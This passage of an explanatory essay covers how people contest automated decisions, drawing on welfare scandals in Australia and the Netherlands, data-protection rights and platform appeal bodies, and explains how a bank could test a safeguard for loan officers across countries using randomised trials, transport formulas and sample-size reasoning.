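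Recipients then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected money from about 381,000 of them, or nearly nine in ten. Not all of them had agreed to pay, since the government took some of the money out of tax refunds. Even so, the unlawful claims went on for years in a country with free courts and low power distance.

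Some Australians appealed to a tribunal and won. In 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that averaged income could not establish a debt. But the tribunal did not publish such rulings, and the government neither challenged them nor applied them to anyone else. Other recipients had no way of learning that their chances were good, so they still thought an appeal was unlikely to succeed.

In the Netherlands, tax officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. They ordered many to repay all their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, because of minor paperwork mistakes. The officials used a risk-scoring model to help select whom to check, and Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model used foreign nationality as a risk factor.

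Many Dutch parents contested the demands and lost. The parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) criticised the courts as well as the government, because judges had for years upheld the rule that a parent who broke any condition must repay everything. The highest administrative court changed its position only in October 2019, and until then even a determined parent with a good lawyer had little chance of winning. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

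These cases favour the institutional view over the idea that people outside the West are too deferential to complain. Officials in all three places put the burden of proof on people with little money, and individual appeals did not stop the errors. The errors were corrected when someone acted for many people at once: an activist in India, lawyers with a class action in Australia, and journalists and members of parliament in the Netherlands. However, all three cases became famous because ordinary appeals had failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often appeals fail in each country.

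They also don't show how willing people would be to appeal if everyone faced the same obstacles. Sambasivan and colleagues cite one indirectly relevant experiment. It compared children in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States, and found that those in all seven societies came to reject arrangements that gave them less than another child. Resentment at unfair treatment seems to be widespread, but a child who turns down a bad deal risks much less than an adult who challenges a welfare office.

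To compare adults' willingness to appeal across countries, researchers would have to give people in each country the same wrong decision, with the same chance of overturning it and the same effort and expense to appeal. The Oversight Board's figures and the welfare scandals come from places where these conditions and people's knowledge of their rights may all differ.

### Legal rights to an explanation or a review

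Several governments have tried to make it easier to contest machine decisions by giving people a legal right to do so. The main provisions in the EU, China, Brazil and South Korea are in personal data laws.

| Law | What people can demand | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Human review and a chance to contest the decision | Covers only significant decisions based solely on automated processing |
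| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An explanation, and the right to refuse a decision made only by a machine | Covers only decisions with a major effect on the person's rights and interests |
| Brazil: General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | A review, and clear information about the criteria | The reviewer need not be human, and companies can withhold trade secrets |
| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | An explanation or review, and in some cases the right to refuse the decision | Covers only fully automated decisions |

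Some countries outside the West also give people rights to contest automated decisions. China's law has been in force since 2021 and South Korea's provision since March 2024. Kenya's 2019 data protection law lets people ask a company to reconsider an automated decision, but India's 2023 law has no equivalent.

If these rights apply only to fully automated decisions, a bank can avoid them by having an employee sign off on every output, as Green pointed out. An oversight design meant to protect applicants could then take away their right to a review.

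European judges have narrowed this gap. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In a 2025 case about an Austrian who could not get a mobile phone contract, it ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed giving companies more room to automate decisions about contracts, so the direction of EU policy is less clear than the court's.

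Brazil's law originally promised a review by a "natural person", but the government removed that requirement in 2019. A bank can now answer a complaint about one program's decision by running another program. If the second program was trained on the same data as the first, it will probably repeat the same mistakes, and applicants who realise this will think they have almost no chance of success.

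Something similar happens on social media without any such law. Meta's AI moderation deletes accounts by mistake, and users can often appeal only through more AI (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*). The Oversight Board long dealt mainly with individual posts. It is now reviewing Meta's approach to disabling accounts for the first time (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

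Some figures exist on how people use a separate EU right. Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets people take a dispute with a platform to an independent body, free or for a small fee, though the law does not require platforms to follow the body's decision. Before that, users could complain to the platform or consider spending time and money on a court case, according to Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies that now hear these disputes.

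Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) counts nearly 10,000 disputes submitted between November 2024 and August 2025, of which over 3,300 were of a kind the centre could handle. The centre had made more than 1,500 decisions by the end of August, and over three-quarters of them went against the platform. At least one in nine disputes therefore led to a decision in the user's favour, thousands of times the rate at the Oversight Board in 2021.

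Europeans sent about 140,000 appeals to the Board in 2024, many times more than the centre received in its first ten months, even though the centre offered a better chance of success. But the centre was new and covered only some platforms, while Meta's users could reach the Board through an app they already had open. Few people may use a legal right, even one with good odds, if they have to discover it for themselves.

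People are more likely to dispute decisions they have good grounds to question, so the centre's success rate does not mean that platforms are wrong three-quarters of the time. Its reviewers also depend on the platforms for evidence. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, says that in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms cannot or will not supply the content at issue. Without it, the reviewers cannot judge whether the suspension was justified.

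## How to test a safeguard in a new country

Suppose a bank has found that a warning helps its loan officers in country A and wants to know whether it will work in country B. The bank needs to measure the safeguard effect in each country by showing the warning to a random half of the officers there and withholding it from the rest. Schooling, wages and habits may differ between the countries, but within each country they will be about the same in both halves.

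### A study that could separate the four views

The bank could also separate disposition from circumstance by promising a random half of the officers in each group that nobody will penalise them for overruling the system. The invented figures below show how much the warning might reduce officers' acceptance of wrong advice, in percentage points, if each view were right. A negative figure means officers accepted more wrong advice with the warning.

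| View | Country A | Country B, usual rules | Country B, with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The psychology is shared | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Culture changes responses | 20 | −5 | −5 |
| Institutions decide | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Safeguards are weak everywhere | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Real results would be harder to interpret. If the warning led to a five-point drop in country B with or without the promise, a supporter of the cultural view could say that officers there resist warnings, while a supporter of shared psychology could say that the officers would have missed the errors anyway. To help decide between these explanations, another group in each country should judge the same files without the AI. Its results would also show whether the files are harder in one country than in the other, a problem that Schultze and Chen designed their rainfall task to avoid.

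The files need both right and wrong recommendations, and the bank should record what officers do with each. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept AI advice when they should. They conclude that trust ratings do not measure this, partly because people can report high trust in a system that happens to agree with them.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, people made a decision, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. This allows a finer measure called relative self-reliance, which is the share of initially correct decisions that people kept after seeing wrong advice. In the next invented example, nobody who started with the wrong answer corrected it after seeing wrong advice.

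| Invented figures, per 100 wrong recommendations | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| First decision was right | 60 | 32 |
| Still right after seeing the advice | 45 | 24 |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 75% |
| Final decision was wrong | 55 | 76 |

Officers in country B make many more wrong decisions, but they stick to a correct judgement just as often. Better evidence about the applicants would probably help them more than a warning about trusting the AI.

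Asking for a first decision is itself one of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested. If everyone in an experiment has to decide first, no group works without a safeguard, and the baseline may look lower than in an ordinary branch. The bank can avoid this by asking for only one decision and using the group without AI to estimate how often officers would have been right unaided.

### Comparing answers across languages

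A trust questionnaire can help explain why officers acted as they did, but comparing countries with it requires measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing on the same scale in every group. A simple model of an answer is:

answer = starting point + loading × trust + noise

The loading is how strongly the answer rises with trust. If the loading differs between countries, the same change in trust moves the answers by different amounts. If the starting point differs, equally trusting people in different countries give different answers, and a researcher who compares averages will mistake this for a difference in trust.

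The questionnaire from the drone experiment in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey shows how easily such problems arise. Chien (2016), in *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, tested whether its loadings were equal across the three countries, with 120 students in each. The loadings for the nine questions that students answered before the task differed between countries (p = 0.024). The question about whether a smartphone improved the student's chances of performing better had a loading of 0.89 in the United States, 0.79 in Turkey and 0.65 in Taiwan. When Chien let that loading vary between countries, the other eight showed no significant difference.

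Chien judged the questionnaire suitable for comparing countries, partly because forcing all the loadings to be equal made the model fit only slightly worse. But the published list of tests doesn't include one for intercepts, which also have to match before countries' averages can be compared.

Differences in translation weaken the finding that American students trusted automation more than Turkish students before the task. The students rated smartphones as a stand-in for automation in general. About three-quarters of the gap came from three questions about the information a phone provides, on which the Americans averaged 4.02 out of 5 and the Turks 3.07. The English and Chinese versions ask about a smartphone, but the Turkish version says "cep telefonu", which means any mobile phone. The Turkish version also changed one of the three questions from whether students were satisfied with the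 information to whether it was sufficient. Turkish students probably pictured a smartphone anyway, so the wording may explain little of the gap, but it is impossible to tell how much from the averages.

People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, even when the translation is perfect. If people in country B give ratings half a point higher than equally trusting people in country A, a randomised experiment removes the problem, because the extra half point appears both with and without the safeguard and cancels out in the comparison. Randomising does not help if people in country B avoid the ends of the scale, so that their ratings move only half as far for the same change in trust. A safeguard with the same effect on trust in both countries would then look half as strong in country B. Counting how many recommendations people accept avoids both problems because it does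 not use a rating scale.

Ratings can also predict behaviour better in one country than in another. The correlation between students' trust in the target finder and how often they followed it was 0.18 among Americans and 0.19 among Taiwanese, but only 0.06 among Turkish students, which could be due to chance. Even the larger correlations account for less than 4% of the variation in behaviour.

A country's published culture score may not describe the people in a study well. In *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues measured power distance among 120 students at each of three universities. Turkish students scored lowest, at 1.56, compared with 1.73 for Americans and 1.96 for Taiwanese students, although Turkey has the highest national score of the three countries. Hofstede collected the original data for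 the national scores from IBM employees between 1967 and 1973.

The students' own power distance scores fit the route-planning results better than the national scores do. Taiwanese students accepted the most detours and Turkish students the fewest, which matches the order of their scores. However, three groups would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and the power distance questionnaire may also have translation problems.

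### Who takes part

*Methods in causal inference part 3* argues that invariance tests do not address biases built into a study's structure, such as those from restricting who takes part. Online panels in poorer countries, for example, may reach mainly urban, educated people. A bank can instead randomise its own staff, including those in rural branches. To study applicants, it could recruit people in person as they leave a branch.

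Researchers also need to record participants' characteristics that might change a safeguard's effect. A second review by Peters and Carman covered 220 user studies of explainable AI, of which 152 set out to test only lay users. In 107 of these, nothing showed that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background. If an explanation's effect depends on what people know about AI, nobody can use such a study to predict the effect in a country where people know less.

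### Carrying an effect from one country to another

If the researchers did record such characteristics, they can sometimes predict the effect in a new country without a trial there. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is justified. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can average the effects using New York's age groups as the weights:

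effect in the new place = sum of (effect in each subgroup × that subgroup's share in the new place)

Suppose a bank has tested a safeguard in country A and given officers there and in the new country a short quiz on AI. It might then group the officers by score, since knowledge of AI predicted how readily people switched their answers in the nine-country aircraft experiment.

| Invented figures | Low knowledge | Middle | High | Average effect |
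|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in wrong advice accepted (percentage points) | 10 | 30 | 20 | |
| Share of officers in country A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 23 |
| Share of officers in country B | 60% | 30% | 10% | 17 |

For country B, the sum is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 17 points. The bank should expect a smaller benefit there than the 23 points it measured in country A, even though officers with the same knowledge respond the same way in both countries.

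The prediction can fail if an unmeasured factor changes the effect. Suppose country A has an appeals office that reopens wrongly refused loans and tells officers about their mistakes, which gives them a reason to act on the safeguard. Country B has no such office, so officers never hear about their mistakes, and the safeguard has only half the effect in every subgroup (5, 15 and 10 points). The true average is 8.5 points, half of what the formula predicted. A larger trial in country A would not reveal the error, because every officer in it works with an appeals office. The bank would need to run a trial in branches without an appeals office or in country B.

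Pearl and Bareinboim show that the formula can also fail when the measured trait is only a proxy for the one that matters. They replace age with language skill, which correlates with age but does not affect how people respond. If New Yorkers learn the language younger and the two cities have the same age distribution, the effect is the same in both, and reweighting by language skill would introduce an error. For the bank, loan experience might be the trait that matters, and quiz scores might correlate with it in country A only because senior officers there took an AI course. If officers in country B are just as experienced but never took the course, the effect there would be 23 points, and the formula would wrongly lower it to 17.

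A third failure arises if the safeguard itself changes the trait, so officers should take the quiz before they see the warning.

Pearl and Bareinboim ask researchers to guard against such errors by drawing a diagram of causes and marking every part that might work differently in the new population. *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* recommends a similar approach for research on behaviour, because listing possible problems and collecting larger data sets do not show which conclusions are justified. The bank still has to know enough about country B to think of the appeals office.

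### How many people the comparison needs

A trial in both countries avoids these assumptions, but it has to be large if the bank wants to know whether the effects differ. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why. Suppose a trial has N people, half of them in each country, and half of each country's group gets the safeguard. If individual results vary by σ, the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty from chance, are:

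average effect: 2σ ÷ √N

difference between the countries' effects: 4σ ÷ √N

The estimated difference in a safeguard's effect between two countries has twice the uncertainty of the estimated average effect, because it compares four groups, each half the size of the two groups used to estimate the average. If the difference is also half as large as the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its uncertainty. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the difference as reliably as the average effect takes 4², or sixteen, times as many people.

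Suppose officers in both countries accept 40% of wrong recommendations, and a safeguard cuts this by 25 points in country A and 15 in country B. The average effect is 20 points, and the difference between the countries is 10 points. If each officer judges one wrong recommendation, the bank needs about 160 officers in total for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, but about 2,500 for the same chance of detecting the difference. The experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. A study of that size would detect the difference about one time in six.

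A study that is too small can mislead even when it finds a difference. With 160 officers, the chance of detecting the difference is about 10%, and the estimates that reach statistical significance are on average more than three times too large.

The factor of sixteen depends on how much the safeguard's effect differs between the two countries. If the effect were 30 points in one country and 10 in the other, the bank would need four times the sample. If it were 40 and zero, the bank would need no extra people. The boldest prediction of the cultural view, that a safeguard can backfire abroad, can therefore be tested with a fairly small sample. About 310 officers would be enough if the safeguard cut acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points in one country and raised it by 10 in the other. Smaller differences, which are also compatible with shared psychology, would take far more officers to detect.

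A statistically significant result in only one of two countries does not show that a safeguard works in that country but not the other. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes this inference as a very common mistake. Suppose the effect is 20 points in country A and 15 in country B, each with a margin of error of 18. Only the first is significant, but the difference is 5 points with a margin of error of about 25, so the trial gives almost no evidence that the countries differ.

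### A cheaper sequence

Few banks will recruit 2,500 officers to test one warning. A bank that only needs to know whether country B's officers catch enough errors can run the test in stages.

A test could begin with interviews of perhaps 15 officers and 15 applicants. Officers would explain the translated warning in their own words, show which documents they check and describe what happened to the last person who overruled the system. Applicants would describe what they would do after a refusal. These interviews cannot measure an effect, but they could reveal problems the transport formula would miss, such as appeals that nobody reads. Okolo and colleagues talked to health workers in India and found that the workers misread an app's explanations.

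Next, the bank runs a small trial with planted errors. It takes old applications whose correct outcome it knows and attaches wrong recommendations to some of them. No real customer suffers because the applications are old. The errors should resemble those the system makes with local borrowers. If 100 officers each judge one planted error, the bank can estimate how often officers accept wrong recommendations to within about 10 percentage points, which would be enough to tell a baseline of 40% from one of 70%.

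The same trial measures the safeguard's effect much less precisely. With 50 officers in each half, the margin of error is about 20 points, so a true benefit of 20 points could easily look like no effect. Giving each officer several planted errors would narrow the margin, though by less than adding the same number of officers would. The bank should not use such an uncertain estimate to plan the size of a later trial.

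After release, the bank can monitor how often officers override the system in each country, but the override rate alone doesn't show how many errors they catch. Suppose officers in country B override 500 of 10,000 recommendations in a month, and 1,000 of the 10,000 are wrong. The officers caught 500 errors if every override corrected one, but only about 50 if they overrode at random. To find out which is closer to the truth, independent reviewers could judge a random 300 files a month without seeing the AI's recommendation. The recommendation would be wrong in about 30 of those files.

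Appeals need a similar check. The bank should record, by country and language, what share of refused applicants appeal and how many succeed. It should also have reviewers examine some uncontested refusals. If they find as many mistakes in country B as in country A, but far fewer people appeal in country B, then accuracy doesn't explain the lower number of appeals. Meta's Oversight Board already publishes appeals by region, but its counts do not show how many wrong decisions went uncontested.

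Monitoring can also measure the safeguard's effect if the bank introduces the warning branch by branch in random order, by comparing branches that already have it with those still waiting. The comparison would also show whether the warning stops working once officers are used to it.

### Rules on where to test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device makers to validate usability with US residents, according to Emergo by UL's *Are US Residents Representative Usability Test Participants for the Entire World?* (2022). The EU's medical device regulation and IEC 62366-1, an international usability standard, don't specify where test users must live, so a maker could satisfy both with users from a single country.

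RegDesk, which summarises device rules for companies, reports that the FDA thinks including people who live outside the US could make the results less accurate and reliable. The same concern applies to using American results abroad. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* describes its recommendations as nonbinding, so they are not strict requirements. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2026 after announcing that it planned only minor updates, so the advice on where participants should live probably still stands.

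FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a companion guidance in use since 1 August 2026, covers when makers should submit new test results. For example, a maker that replaces an infusion pump's old monochrome screen with a touchscreen should run a new test with users and submit the results. A maker that improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut, but leaves the screen unchanged, needs to submit only a short justification and a summary.

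Relying on an earlier user test when the algorithm changes but the screen doesn't makes sense if the purpose is to check that doctors can operate the software. It is less suitable for testing human oversight, because a better algorithm may make different mistakes, and doctors who learned to catch the old ones could miss the new ones. A bank has the same problem if it retrains its credit scoring system on borrowers in another country and keeps the same screen. To show that loan officers there can do what Article 14 of the EU's AI Act expects of overseers, the bank would have to test them on the errors the retrained system makes.
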